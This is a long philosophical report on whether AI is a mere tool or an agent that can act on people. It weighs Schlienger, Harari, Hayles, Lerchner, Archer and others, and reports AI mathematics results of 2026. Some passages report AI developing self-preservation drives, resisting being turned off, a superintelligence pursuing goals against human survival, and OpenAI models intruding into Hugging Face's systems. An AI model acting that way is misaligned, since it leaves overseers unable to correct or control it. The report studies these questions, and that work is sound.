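# Does AI do things to people, or is it a tool whose dangers lie in human use?

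## The question and the two answers

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the building of computer systems that do work for which people need thought, such as writing, translating, programming and proving theorems. The people who build these systems, and the philosophers and historians who write about them, disagree about where the dangers come from. Some hold that AI is a tool and that, as with a hammer or a car, the danger lies in what people do with it. Others hold that an AI system does its own thinking and can therefore do things to people that nobody asked it to do. The answer affects who should be held responsible for harm and whether it is enough for governments to regulate the people and companies that use AI.

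In *The Fallacy of Autonomous AI* (2024), Dominik Schlienger, who works on music and technology at the University of the Arts Helsinki, separates the question of how we do AI from the question of what AI does to us. If AI is a tool like any other, an extension of our own cognition (the processing of information involved in thinking), then its dangers lie in what we do with it. If AI has some other, non-human kind of cognition, then it may do things to us. Schlienger argues that AI is a tool because computers run on code, which Schlienger considers a human language. In this report, the *extension view* is that AI carries on human thinking and does none of its own, so its dangers lie in what people do with it. The *other view* is that AI does its own, non-human thinking and can act on people.

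The second conditional concludes only that something is possible, and an argument about cognition alone cannot show that it is a danger. Schlienger grants that machines with cognitive abilities would be no problem in themselves, since people already deal with other cognitive beings. A system that thinks in its own way might have no means of affecting anyone, or might do only what people ask. To show that AI does things to people, one would have to identify a particular system and show that it had the means to affect them and that its harmful behaviour did not simply carry out a request.

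Even if no AI has any cognition of its own, it doesn't follow that AI can't do things to people. An avalanche has no cognition, and it buries people. Defenders of the extension view can reply that an avalanche merely has effects, whereas acting on someone takes agency, the capacity to act, but philosophers disagree about what agency requires. An AI might also both extend human cognition and have its own. A chess program might do both, since it extends its owner's preparation and works out moves that no person has thought of. Finally, "what we do with it" can mean what the user asks for, or everything people do with AI, from design and training to sale. The claim that AI's dangers lie in what we do with it is much easier to defend in the broader sense.

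### Harari and Margaryan

Yuval Noah Harari, the historian who wrote *Sapiens*, holds the other view. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he called AI an agent because it can learn, change and make decisions by itself, according to the transcript on tubescript.cc. The owner of an ordinary knife decides whether to use it to cut salad or to murder someone, but Harari described AI as "a knife that can decide by itself". According to Digital Watch's summary of the session, *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he thinks this is serious because people have always defined themselves by their capacity to think and to organise society with words, and AI now masters words.

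He has not softened his view since. In August, according to 凤凰网's *《人类简史》作者赫拉利：现在就应抵制赋予AI权利* (2026), a Chinese news report, he warned that if people come to debate rights for AI, AI systems will know about the debate and steer it. In October he ranked fascism below the worst case, saying "Fascism is still human", according to the headline of The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026). His knife example illustrates what he means by an agent, but it doesn't establish whether any present system is one.

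In *AI is not an agent* (August 2025), Anoush Margaryan, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, replied to an earlier version of the claim, which Harari had made on *The Daily Show*. Margaryan sorts ways of talking about AI into three groups, which treat it as a competitor, a collaborator or a tool. Harari's remark belongs to the first group, and Margaryan defends the third. Margaryan defines agency as acting with forethought, intentionality, "self-reactiveness and self-reflexivity". This closely follows the psychologist Albert Bandura's account of human agency, in which an agent forms intentions, anticipates their results, holds its own conduct to a standard and can examine its own thinking. Margaryan writes that machines are not currently capable of this. That is also a reason not to see AI as a collaborator, since real collaboration requires partners of similar standing.

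Harari's standard is much lower than Margaryan's. Harari requires only that a system make decisions without a person making them, while Margaryan requires much of what makes an adult answerable for their actions. A system could meet the first standard but not the second, and then each of them would be right on their own terms. Because Margaryan's denial includes the word "currently", it is a claim about present machines that could go out of date, and the essay offers no test for telling when it has.

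Margaryan also mixes recommendation with description, since Margaryan thinks AI *should* stay under human control. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, took a similar position in 2025. 凤凰网 quotes him as arguing that AI should serve people and should not develop its own motives, desires and goals. Someone who warns against that must think it could happen. Margaryan also worries about people growing dependent on AI and the logic embedded in it, so even a firm defender of the view that AI is a tool expects it to affect its users.

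### What experts and podcast guests believe

Specialists divide along a similar line. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or work experience in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. P(doom) is slang for the probability a person gives to an AI catastrophe. Field drew nine statements from objections AI researchers raised in 42 earlier interviews, and asked respondents to rate their agreement with each from 1 to 5. Four statements covered matters such as whether AI might have a welfare of its own and whether safety work wastes time. The other five fell into two clusters, meaning that people who agreed with one statement in a cluster tended to agree with the others in it. Field labels the clusters AI as a "controllable tool" and AI as an "uncontrollable agent".

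| Statement, in short | Cluster | Share agreeing | Safety researchers (mean) | Academics (mean) | Industry (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | Tool | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| People overstate the catastrophic risks | Tool | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off an AI that behaves badly | Tool | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | Agent | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
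| Technical researchers should worry about catastrophic risks | Agent | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The safety researchers differ widely from the other two groups on the off switch and on the size of the risk, but all three hold similar views on whether AIs will develop drives of their own. Opinions within the groups are also more mixed than the groups' names suggest. If 43% of respondents think people overstate the risks and 77% think researchers should worry about them, at least a fifth think both.

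Field's most striking result is that respondents who knew ideas from AI safety research were less likely to see AI as a tool under human control. One such idea is "instrumental convergence", which holds that systems with different final goals would pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Only 21% of respondents knew this idea well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. Among those who knew it, 29% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41% of the rest. Another idea is "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Among those familiar with it, 15% thought we can always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

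Field suggests that some of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. Respondents who knew about instrumental convergence were less likely to agree that people overstate the risks (the correlation was -0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation). Field may be right, but people who already worry about AI also have more reason to read the research, and a survey taken at one moment cannot separate the two explanations. Field also gave each respondent one of four short passages to read, three of them warnings about technology by well-known writers, and opinions hardly changed. If unfamiliarity were the main cause, one would expect the passages to have had a little more effect, though they were short.

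Field's figures are good evidence that both outlooks exist among specialists, but poor evidence of how many hold each. Field emailed 1,090 people. About one in ten replied, and 87 reached the last third of the questionnaire. People interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. At most about ten respondents were safety researchers, and most of them came from the Cambridge fellowship under which Field did the work. The tool cluster's central statement is also about *future* AIs, so a respondent could call today's systems tools and still disagree with it.

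In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) studied the reasoning behind such opinions on the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews, many with AI researchers and executives. They treated each opinion as a chain from premises to a conclusion, and sorted the premises into five kinds: facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and value judgements. Two language models extracted the chains independently, and a third compared and merged the results. The first version, from December 2025, covered 463 episodes. A larger version, from September 2026, kept 1,943 conclusions about the risks and effects of AI, and grouped the chains on human extinction by the mechanism they describe.

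One of those groups matches the extension view almost exactly. Under the heading "Risk is human misuse, not autonomous AI agency", Truong and colleagues counted eight chains from eight speakers. These argue that AI systems are tools without a will of their own, that the harm comes from human decisions which AI enables or amplifies, and that the danger to civilisation therefore starts with people. On the pessimistic side, 14 chains from 12 speakers described a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) pursuing goals at odds with human survival. But seven of the pessimists also feared that a few states or companies would use AI to control whole populations, and three feared misuse by malevolent individuals. The researchers read the two sides as differing here over whether misuse is a danger instead of autonomous systems or in addition to them.

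These counts cover only arguments by guests whom one host invited, so they are weak evidence of opinion at large. The extraction seems sound because two doctoral students checked 200 of the chains and both accepted 196 without reservation. However, they checked them against summaries that language models had also written. Other results vary more between versions. Definitions accounted for 17% of the root disagreements about extinction in the first version and 4% in the second, so the method doesn't consistently show whether people are merely quarrelling over the word "tool". Disagreements about what causes what were the most common root in both versions, at 37% and 40%.

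In the first version, Truong and colleagues also count the nature of the risk, whether human misuse or something inherent in advanced AI, among the questions that evidence can do little to settle. That is probably true of the question as podcast guests put it, but less convincing for narrower questions. An investigator can check, for example, whether a given system did what its user asked.

### How a language model becomes an AI agent

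Most of the systems at issue today are language models or have one at their core. To build a language model, developers first collect a very large amount of text, most of it human writing, and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They then set up a neural network, a long series of calculations containing billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The network takes a stretch of text and calculates a probability for every token that might come next.

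At the start these probabilities are useless. For each token that comes next in the text, the training program computes a penalty of -log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave that token. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The program then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this across the whole collection. To write something, the finished model picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. People write the training program and choose what goes into it, but nobody writes down what the model should answer.

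A model at this stage continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore train it further, first on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, and each attempt gets a score, called the reward. The score may come from people who compare answers, from a second model that predicts what those people would prefer, or from an automatic check, such as whether software passes its tests. The training program then adjusts the weights to make attempts with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely, in proportion to how far each score is from the average. Developers choose the tasks and the score but not how the model comes to score well, and the score is only a proxy for what they wanted.

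A model's weights ordinarily stay fixed while people use it, and its developers change them by training it again. A chatbot can take account of everything earlier in a conversation, but it does not "learn and change by itself" in the strong sense Harari's phrase suggests.

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions over many steps. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a faulty program. The model produces text that serves as a command to run the program's tests. The software runs the command and adds the result to the text, and the model then produces another command, perhaps to open a file or change a line. This can go on for hundreds of rounds. The programmer has chosen the task, and someone has decided which commands the software will accept, but no person picks the individual steps. Both sides can accept this description, and calling the system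 an "agent" does not settle whether it has agency. Harari would emphasize that no person picks the steps, while Margaryan would emphasize that a person chose the task.

### The extended mind

*The Extended Mind* (1998), by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, is the best-known defence of the idea that something outside the head can be part of a person's thinking. They start from the principle that if a process outside the head does a job we would call thinking if it happened inside, then it is part of the person's thinking. For instance, players of the video game Tetris turn the falling blocks on the screen to see where they fit. This takes about a third of a second, while turning a block in imagination takes about one second. Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to count only the turning done in imagination as thought.

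Their main example extends the argument from thinking to belief. Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook he always carries. He hears of the same exhibition, looks up the address in the notebook, and goes too. We say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she called it to mind. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

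Clark and Chalmers do not count everything a person might look up as part of the mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because he routinely consults it when it is relevant, can easily get at its contents, and automatically trusts what he finds there. They add that he consciously accepted each entry earlier and wrote it down for that reason, though they are unsure whether belief requires this. A language model's fresh answer cannot meet this last condition, since the user has never seen the answer before. Other philosophers, notably Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, reject the whole argument because they think a notebook can be tightly connected to a mind without being part of it.

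In *Extending Minds with Generative AI*, Clark (2025) applies the idea to current systems and says it is "our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems" out of biological and other resources. This supports the extension view's claim that AI can carry on human thinking, but not its claim that AI does no thinking of its own. In 1998, Clark and Chalmers had already allowed that other people might also serve this role, as a notebook does. They suggested that in an unusually close couple, one partner's memory could hold some of the other's beliefs, and the partner who remembers still has a mind of their own.

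## The argument that AI is an extension of human thought

The extended mind thesis cannot show that AI does no thinking, because a partner who remembers things for someone still has a mind of their own. Schlienger tries to show it by comparing computers to tools, writing that "the computer is to the brain what the hammer is to the hand." He argues that people wrote the language on which computers run, so whatever thinking goes on when a computer runs is theirs.

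### Schlienger's premises

Schlienger begins with musicians, who think of the body as an instrument and of the instrument as an extension of the body. He places body, tool and machine on one scale, according to how much the user's body takes part in the work. A violinist has to keep moving the bow, whereas a person who has started a washing machine can leave the room. He hypothesizes that human agency moves elsewhere towards the machine end of the scale, though it seems to shrink, and that a machine involves more agents than a hand tool does.

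Schlienger draws on earlier writers on technology to identify these agents. The French philosopher Gilbert Simondon held that automation matters more economically and socially than technically. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman describes machines that seem autonomous as socio-material arrangements, meaning equipment together with the people who make it work. Schlienger's clearest example is software, because he says humans wrote every line of it as a community of programmers, hardware designers and users. He infers that the agency that does a machine's thinking is human, however automated the machine is.

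Suchman's description is plausible, but Schlienger's conclusion doesn't follow from it. A shepherd, a whistle and a sheepdog also form an arrangement of people and other things, and the dog does some of the thinking. Schlienger therefore needs a reason why a computer could not contribute thinking of its own, and he looks for one in the nature of code.

The linguist Ferdinand de Saussure explained meaning through oppositions, arguing that a word gets its meaning from how it differs from other words. Binary code also rests on an opposition, between 0 and 1, and Schlienger thinks that in both cases complicated meanings arise from many simple oppositions. He then takes an example from Umberto Eco, who studied signs, of a watergate connected to a control station downstream. The wire carries only a physical signal. The signal becomes a sign when someone recognises that it stands for something else,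 such as a rise in the water, and a code links each signal to what it stands for.

Schlienger takes the idea of *iterability* from the philosopher Jacques Derrida. A letter remains readable after its writer has died, and someone can quote a sentence from it in a new setting, where it may mean something different. Similarly, a stranger can run a program years later on another computer. Schlienger concludes that code is writing in Derrida's sense, and so one of the systems in which humans make meaning. Like other writing, it produces meaning only when someone activates it. He therefore says that we do AI, and that AI cannot act on us. He considers it logically impossible for a machine to be a "cognising other", a thinker separate from people.

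The need for activation only weakly supports that conclusion. Somebody has to start a program, but it may then run for months, and someone who wakes a sleeper does not do the sleeper's thinking. Schlienger also concedes that anything that runs could in theory think, and that denying this would be a prejudice in favour of humans. His only reason for excluding computers is that they run on code that humans wrote, so his argument depends almost entirely on that premise.

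### Hayles on cognition without consciousness

N. Katherine Hayles, the literary scholar whom Schlienger is answering, holds that some machines do have cognition. In *Unthought* (2017) she defines it as a process that interprets information in contexts that connect it with meaning. Interpretation requires choice, but this means only that the system can respond in more than one way and selects a response according to the information, which takes neither free will nor consciousness. By this definition, a plant that senses insects eating its leaves and releases a defensive chemical has cognition, but a glacier doesn't, because it has no alternatives to select from. Much human cognition also happens outside awareness, as when the brain picks out a pattern before the person notices it.

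Hayles includes technical systems for the same reason she includes plants. One example is the network that controls the traffic lights of Los Angeles. Sensors in the roads detect cars, computers adjust the timing of the lights, engineers step in when something unusual happens, and drivers respond to all of this. Hayles calls such a combination a *cognitive assemblage*. It resembles one of Suchman's arrangements, except that part of the thinking takes place in the equipment. In *Bacteria to AI* (2025), she extends the account into a single framework that covers bacteria, plants, animals, people and some AI systems. In her view, people and computers have become symbionts, biologists' term for different organisms that live in close dependence on each other.

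Under Hayles's definition, non-human cognition is common and mostly harmless, so finding it in a language model would not be a sign of danger. Schlienger accepts that plants may have cognition but thinks computers differ from them in kind, because people wrote the computers' code. He argues that anyone who treats the two alike reads human thinking into plants. That conclusion follows only if the cognition in a computer is human, which Hayles denies.

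They also disagree about whether code is a language like others. Hayles argued in *My Mother Was a Computer* that code lacks iterability, because a program may become unintelligible in a new context, such as a different programming language. Schlienger answers that the operating system and the hardware are part of the writing too, and that ordinary language has the same limits. A 200-year-old French text, for example, means something slightly different today. Italians may find it opaque but readable, and most English speakers cannot understand it at all.

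Schlienger has the stronger argument in this exchange, but it does little to support his case. Iterability means that writing keeps working without its writer. *Language Models as Semiotic Machines* (2024) uses Derrida to reach nearly the opposite conclusion from his, that a system of signs produces meaning through the differences among its signs, however near or far they are from any mind. If that reading is right, showing that code is writing in Derrida's sense weakens the link between a program's meaning and the people who wrote it.

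### Behaviour that nobody wrote

AI systems now write much of the code that programmers used to write, so the premise that humans wrote every line is no longer literally true. University of the Arts Helsinki's *AI does not threaten the world, but humans do* repeats that premise in its summary of Schlienger's work. Some AI-written code does things that no earlier program did. For example, mathematicians have competed to find ever smaller programs whose behaviour the standard axioms of mathematics cannot settle. The smallest known had 393 states (a measure of a program's size) until October 2026, when Jeffrey Ketchersid used agents running Anthropic's model Claude to find one with 335, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson records in *Podcast about the Topic* (2026).

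Schlienger could answer that people invented the programming languages and wrote most of the text from which the models learned. He would have more difficulty with the fact that a model's behaviour depends mainly on its weights, not its code. A simple filter for unwanted email, for example, might count how often the words "lottery" and "invoice" occur in a message, multiply each count by a weight, add the results and reject the message if the total is above 1. With a weight of 2 for "lottery" and 0 for "invoice", it rejects messages that mention lotteries. If the weights are swapped, it rejects messages that mention invoices instead, although the code is identical. If a training program set the weights from examples, nobody wrote the difference between the two filters, and nobody could find it by reading the code. The same is true of a language model, on a far larger scale.

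Schlienger discusses a related objection, that his argument covers only simple if/then programs. He replies that one might as well say linguistics covers only if/then meanings. Language and code both build complexity from simple oppositions, and he thinks this holds even for quantum computers. He also quotes Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, who argued in 2021 that training text gives language models access only to the form of language, not to its meaning. On their account, a chatbot understands nothing, and the people who read its output supply all the meaning.

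The first part of this reply answers anyone who thinks that simple rules cannot produce complicated behaviour. Wheeler's *Autonomy* describes a good example, Craig Reynolds's computer simulation of birds. Each bird follows three rules, which are roughly to stay clear of its neighbours, stay near them, and match their speed. The birds form flocks that hold together as they pass obstacles, although no rule mentions a flock. But Reynolds wrote all three rules. The people who train a language model don't write the equivalent of those rules, and Schlienger's point about complexity gives no reason to credit them with doing so.

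Bender and Gebru's argument does cover learned behaviour, but it does not depend on code being a language, so Schlienger's argument does not support it. Their argument also applies only to systems that learn from human text. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, trained for three days using only games against itself. It surpassed the earlier version that had beaten the best human player, according to a report by the student Tennyson Bardwell that Aaronson published. People supplied the rules of Go and the training program, but AlphaGo Zero's strategy did not come from a programmer or a human player.

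Wheeler follows the philosopher Margaret Boden in treating autonomy as a matter of degree. Boden's first measure is how far a system's own history, rather than its initial programming, has shaped its responses. By this measure, a trained model is more autonomous than Reynolds's birds. Her other two measures are how far a system organises itself and how far it can reflect on its own workings and change them. Wheeler thinks that even a system that scored high on all three would not be fully autonomous, because full autonomy requires a system to arrive at a life-plan of its own. Learned behaviour therefore shows that people did not write everything a machine does, but it does not show that the machine is an agent in any strong sense.

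Even if every meaning in a model came from people, that would not rule out the model being a separate thinker. Children learn their words and many of their opinions from parents and teachers, and nobody concludes that the parents are doing the children's thinking. Schlienger might reply that a child has a body and can test what adults say against experience. That difference may be important, but the argument would then depend on what a child has besides language.

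Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, question the contrast between human thought and AI by examining the human side. They follow the philosopher Charles Peirce in holding that all thought depends on signs and earlier thoughts, so people don't start with meanings that owe nothing to others. They also object that critics of AI compare a person who has colleagues, instruments and libraries with a model that has none of these. Even so, they do not think that models understand anything. They argue that a model automates one phase of writing, the production of fluent and suitable text, and that meaning arises from the whole practice of prompting the model and interpreting, checking and using its text. Studying how the text is produced therefore can't show whether a legal argument is sound, any more than studying the movements of a pen could.

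This is a better account than Schlienger's, since it doesn't require people to have written every line. But it leaves the question of agency less settled than Cabitza and Colombo suppose, because a scientist's work also gets its meaning from a wider practice of instruments, journals and criticism, yet the scientist still does some of the thinking.

### Lerchner's argument from computation

Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that it makes no difference how a program came about. *The Abstraction Fallacy* (Lerchner, 2026) argues that computation could never produce conscious experience, because a physical process becomes a computation only when someone conscious interprets it as one. PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026) reports that Lerchner was writing for himself, not his employer, and that the paper was downloaded 28,304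 times within six weeks.

He starts from the standard definition of computation. A machine in physical state *p* carries out a computation if some mapping *f* connects its physical states with abstract ones, so that *f*(*p*) = *A*. When the laws of physics take the machine from *p* to *p*′, *f*(*p*′) must equal *A*′, the state that the computation's rules require next. In a pocket calculator, for instance, if certain voltages stand for "2 + 3", the voltages that follow must stand for "5".

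Lerchner claims that the mapping cannot reside in the machine. Physics can make a transistor settle near 5 volts, but someone has to decide to treat 4.9 and 5.1 volts as the same symbol, "1". Lerchner calls this person the *mapmaker*, and gives the example of a device that steps through a fixed sequence of voltages. Depending on the mapping, the sequence could be a melody, the same melody backwards or a stream of share prices, and nothing in the voltages determines which. The mapmaker also needs concepts to attach to the symbols, and Lerchner holds that concepts come from experience, as the concept of red comes from seeing red things. Experience must therefore exist before computation can, so computation cannot produce it.

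Some researchers think this kind of argument doesn't apply to neural networks, because they work with continuous quantities rather than symbols. Lerchner replies that a computer stores each of those quantities as a number from a finite set, and that this set is an alphabet people chose. He thinks even a chip that worked with continuous charges would need someone to say which charges count as a result. He also thinks a robot body wouldn't help. He accepts that cameras and other sensors can connect a system's symbols with things in the world, but argues that a weather model with live sensors is still not the atmosphere, just as a processor that simulates photosynthesis makes no glucose.

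Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, rejects Lerchner's starting point. In Harvard's *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial* (2025), he says that brains are literally computers. According to an interview introduction from the Poggio Lab, his book *What Is Intelligence?* argues that intelligence is prediction and can exist in any material, so language models are really intelligent. If he is right, some computation went on in brains long before anyone was there to interpret it, and Lerchner has the order backwards. The melody example is also less decisive than it looks, because once someone connects the device to a loudspeaker, it plays a particular tune, whatever mapping an observer prefers.

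But the dispute about AI's dangers does not depend on how this one is settled. Lerchner himself says that a logic gate switches because the voltage crosses a threshold, not because of what the symbols mean. The voltage is enough to move a robot's arm or send a payment. The comparison with photosynthesis is misleading here because photosynthesis produces a substance, whereas a computer that works out a chess move produces a real chess move. A message that a computer composes can likewise persuade someone as well as any other. A reply to Lerchner on the forum LessWrong has this point in its title, *Computation enables action exploding the simulation fallacy*.

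Lerchner concludes that even artificial general intelligence, a system with the full range of human abilities, would be a "non-sentient tool". If his argument works, it supports the claim that such a system would not be sentient. To show that it would be a tool, he would also have to show that only something with experience can act.

### Archer and Wiltsche on sedimented meaning

Lerchner allows that AI might imitate thought perfectly, so nothing a machine did could count as evidence against his view. Ken Archer, who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, and the philosopher Harald Wiltsche defend a version of the extension view that is more open to refutation. They draw on phenomenology, the study of the structure of experience, and especially on the work of its founder, Edmund Husserl.

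In *Language, maths, and code extend the human mind out into the world*, Wiltsche and Archer begin with someone walking round a car. The colours and outlines keep changing, but the person sees one car throughout. Then the person notices a scratch, stops, and thinks of the car as red, smooth and damaged. In their view, perception had already organised the car as a single thing that stays the same through change, and the words only express this. Such distinctions gradually settle into language. In Microsoft's *Extending Human Intelligence Through AI*, they argue that language models learn how these settled concepts relate to one another and then extend those relations. This would explain why models write well on so many subjects. It would also explain why they make things up, since experience keeps correcting people's beliefs while a model continues patterns within text.

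In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, written with the Oxford student Nobel Suhendra, Archer (2026) describes language models as "plot extenders". A person whose plans keep failing can ask whether the obstacles are merely technical or whether the plan never made sense. Archer argues that a model can only continue the plot from inside and cannot find the plot itself absurd. He compares models to past chess engines, which could beat anyone but never register that a game was pointless. He says that giving a model a body, tools or the ability to learn from outcomes would not change this by itself, because the system could still treat every setback as one more problem to solve.

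Archer argues that people who fear rogue AI contradict themselves, because they imagine a machine with general intelligence that is too limited to see when carrying out a command literally would be absurd. A machine with truly general intelligence, he says, would step back and clarify the command. He interprets the intrusion by OpenAI's models into the company Hugging Face's systems in the same way. But the contradiction arises only if general intelligence includes a willingness to question one's orders. Archer himself observes that people often carry out other people's plans without thinking, and such people can be highly capable. A system might also understand that nobody wanted a certain result and bring it about anyway.

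Archer goes further on a page introducing *AI is Not Artificial*, a summary of his research with Wiltsche. He concludes that because AI presupposes human intelligence, it is not beyond human understanding or control. But financial markets presuppose human intelligence too, and nobody fully understands or controls them.

The theory predicts that models will do well on familiar patterns of reasoning and badly when a problem requires a new combination of concepts, because they lack the understanding that, Archer and Wiltsche write, allows people to "generate genuinely new conceptual relations". As evidence, they cite the *compositionality gap*. Ofir Press and colleagues, who introduced the term in 2022, measured how often a model could answer two simple questions correctly but not the question that combined them. A model might correctly give a singer's birth year and the winner of a golf tournament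 that year, but fail to name the winner when asked who won the tournament in the year the singer was born. In the GPT-3 family, the gap did not shrink as the models grew, but it narrowed when Press and colleagues had them write out intermediate steps, which suggests that it was not a fixed limit.

### The mathematical results of 2026

Mathematics is a good place to test these predictions, because experts can tell whether a result is new and a computer can often check whether it is right. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number grows only very slightly faster than *n*. In May 2026 an OpenAI model found arrangements with about *n*^(1+ε) such pairs, where ε is around 10⁻³⁸, which is tiny but enough to refute the conjecture. The model used advanced results from algebraic number theory, according to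 *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* (Aaronson, 2026). The mathematician Will Sawin soon improved the construction to about *n*^1.014 pairs.

This fits the extension view fairly well, because the model applied theories that people had developed and a person then took the work further. It fits less well with the prediction that models are weak at combining concepts, because the model combined geometry and number theory that mathematicians had known for years but had not put together in this way.

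The October results are harder to explain as a continuation of what people had written. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that on 6 October OpenAI released 372 results in mathematics and related fields, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Subhash Khot's conjecture concerns equations that each give the difference between two unknown numbers on a clock with *p* hours. For example, on a five-hour clock, no choice of numbers satisfies all three of the equations *x*₁ − *x*₂ = 3, *x*₂ − *x*₃ = 4 and *x*₁ − *x*₃ = 1, because adding the first two gives *x*₁ − *x*₃ = 7, which is 2 on that clock.

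In some very large systems of this kind, a choice of numbers exists that satisfies 99% of the equations. Khot conjectured that, if *p* is large enough, it is NP-hard to find a choice that satisfies even 1% of the equations in such a system, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most researchers believe that no fast method exists for NP-hard tasks. The conjecture implies that, for many problems of finding the best arrangement, no fast method can do much better than a standard approximation method.

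Proofs in this area often rely on a code, which spreads information over many positions so that someone can test the whole by checking a few. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who is married to Aaronson, had been working on the conjecture since about 2009. Aaronson says that after a first look she texted him that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". It did not use the long code or the short code, the two she named as familiar. She also thought there might be another proof using a more natural code.

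By the end of October Moshkovitz had studied the proof with Khot and other specialists, and with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. She still regarded the main innovation as a new code construction, but she could now describe it as "Hadamard with a noise test". The Hadamard code, which is old, turns two bits *a* and *b* into the four values 0, *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*, where 1 + 1 counts as 0, and treats longer messages the same way. A noise test checks whether the code's values stay mostly the same under small random changes. These ingredients are human, as a defender of the extension view may point out, but mathematicians also build new constructions from old ingredients, and nobody says that they are only continuing their predecessors' work. If Moshkovitz's example doesn't count among Archer and Wiltsche's "genuinely new conceptual relations", it is hard to see which human discoveries would.

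People had also been making progress on the conjecture. Three computer scientists who had heard rumours of the AI proof hurried to publish a milestone of their own, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026). A day before OpenAI's release, Virginia Williams and Josh Alman published another result whose crucial idea came from AI, in this case an Anthropic model. It was a faster method for the 3SUM problem, which asks whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. Researchers had believed for half a century that nothing could do substantially better than about *n*² steps. The new method takes about *n*^1.9992.

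In another case, AI helped find a mathematical object that an influential 1996 paper had ruled out. Quanta Magazine reports that mathematicians now think the paper was wrong. A system that only carried forward what people had written should have tended to repeat the mistake.

The October results also show weaknesses. OpenAI tried its model on about 4,000 open problems and solved roughly one in ten, and it had to retract one result, on the Hodge conjecture, because of a sign error. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper almost unreadable without AI help, with citations that were often irrelevant and references to earlier work that did not explain why it applied. This looks much like what Archer would expect, a text that has the form of scholarship but shows little sense of what a reader needs. But the paper's proof is correct, and it came with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer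 check every step.

When OpenAI released the proofs, almost nobody understood any of them. Schlienger holds that people make all the meaning in what computers do, so he could say that the proofs acquired meaning only when mathematicians began to work through them. The word "meaning" can be used that way, but then a machine could work out the solution to a famous problem before anyone understood it, and the extension view would no longer imply that machines do no thinking of their own.

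Training may explain how models got this far. The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* argues that reinforcement learning is disproving critics' claim that language models are "glorified autocomplete". When an automatic check determines the reward, training favours whatever passes, including steps that nobody has written down. Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* accepts that such training takes models beyond the patterns in their original data, but still calls what they do parroting, arguing that developers have only changed what the models parrot. If parroting can include finding a new proof, the word no longer implies a lack of novelty.

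A better defence of Archer's position is that a mathematical problem is a closed world, like a game of chess, because the goal is fixed in advance and nobody expects the solver to ask whether it is worth pursuing. The results of 2026 therefore count strongly against the claim that models cannot produce new conceptual relations, but they provide little evidence about whether a model can question its instructions when they prove absurd in practice. Testing that would require tasks in which the sensible response is to stop or to ask what the user wants.

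After the October proofs, Cosma Shalizi and Henry Farrell defended the extension view in *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture* (2026). They oppose those who expect a machine god, and argue that the agents' abilities come from what people have already made and recorded. They may well be right about the source of those abilities. But unlike ordinary storybooks, agents can affect people who never chose to use them.

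## Whether the dangers of a tool lie only in its use

Even if Schlienger is right that AI does no thinking of its own, it takes a further argument to show that its dangers lie in what people do with it, just as it does for guns or cars. The general claim, which philosophers call the *neutrality thesis*, is that only the uses of a technology are good or bad, not the technology itself. Most philosophers of technology reject it, but many other people take it for granted. *Technology and Neutrality* (Heyndels 2023) cites the linguist Noam Chomsky, who reportedly said that a hammer doesn't care whether someone builds a house with it or crushes a skull. The mathematician Hannah Fry makes the same point with GPS, which began as a way to launch nuclear missiles and now helps deliver pizzas.

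### Pitt's argument for neutrality

Joseph Pitt is one of the few philosophers who have defended the thesis at length. In *Guns Don't Kill, People Kill*, Pitt (2014) defines a value as someone's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which motivates what they do. He imagines the plans of a bridge whose designer supposedly built racism into it. The plans show the height of the bridge, the depth of the roadbed and many other numbers, and Pitt asks how anyone could tell which of them is the racism. An observer of the bridge itself would find only bricks, stones and pavement. Pitt also asks whose values an object would contain. At Virginia Tech, the president sees the football stadium as a symbol of prestige, the players see it as a step towards a professional career, and the students see it as a symbol of everything good about the university.

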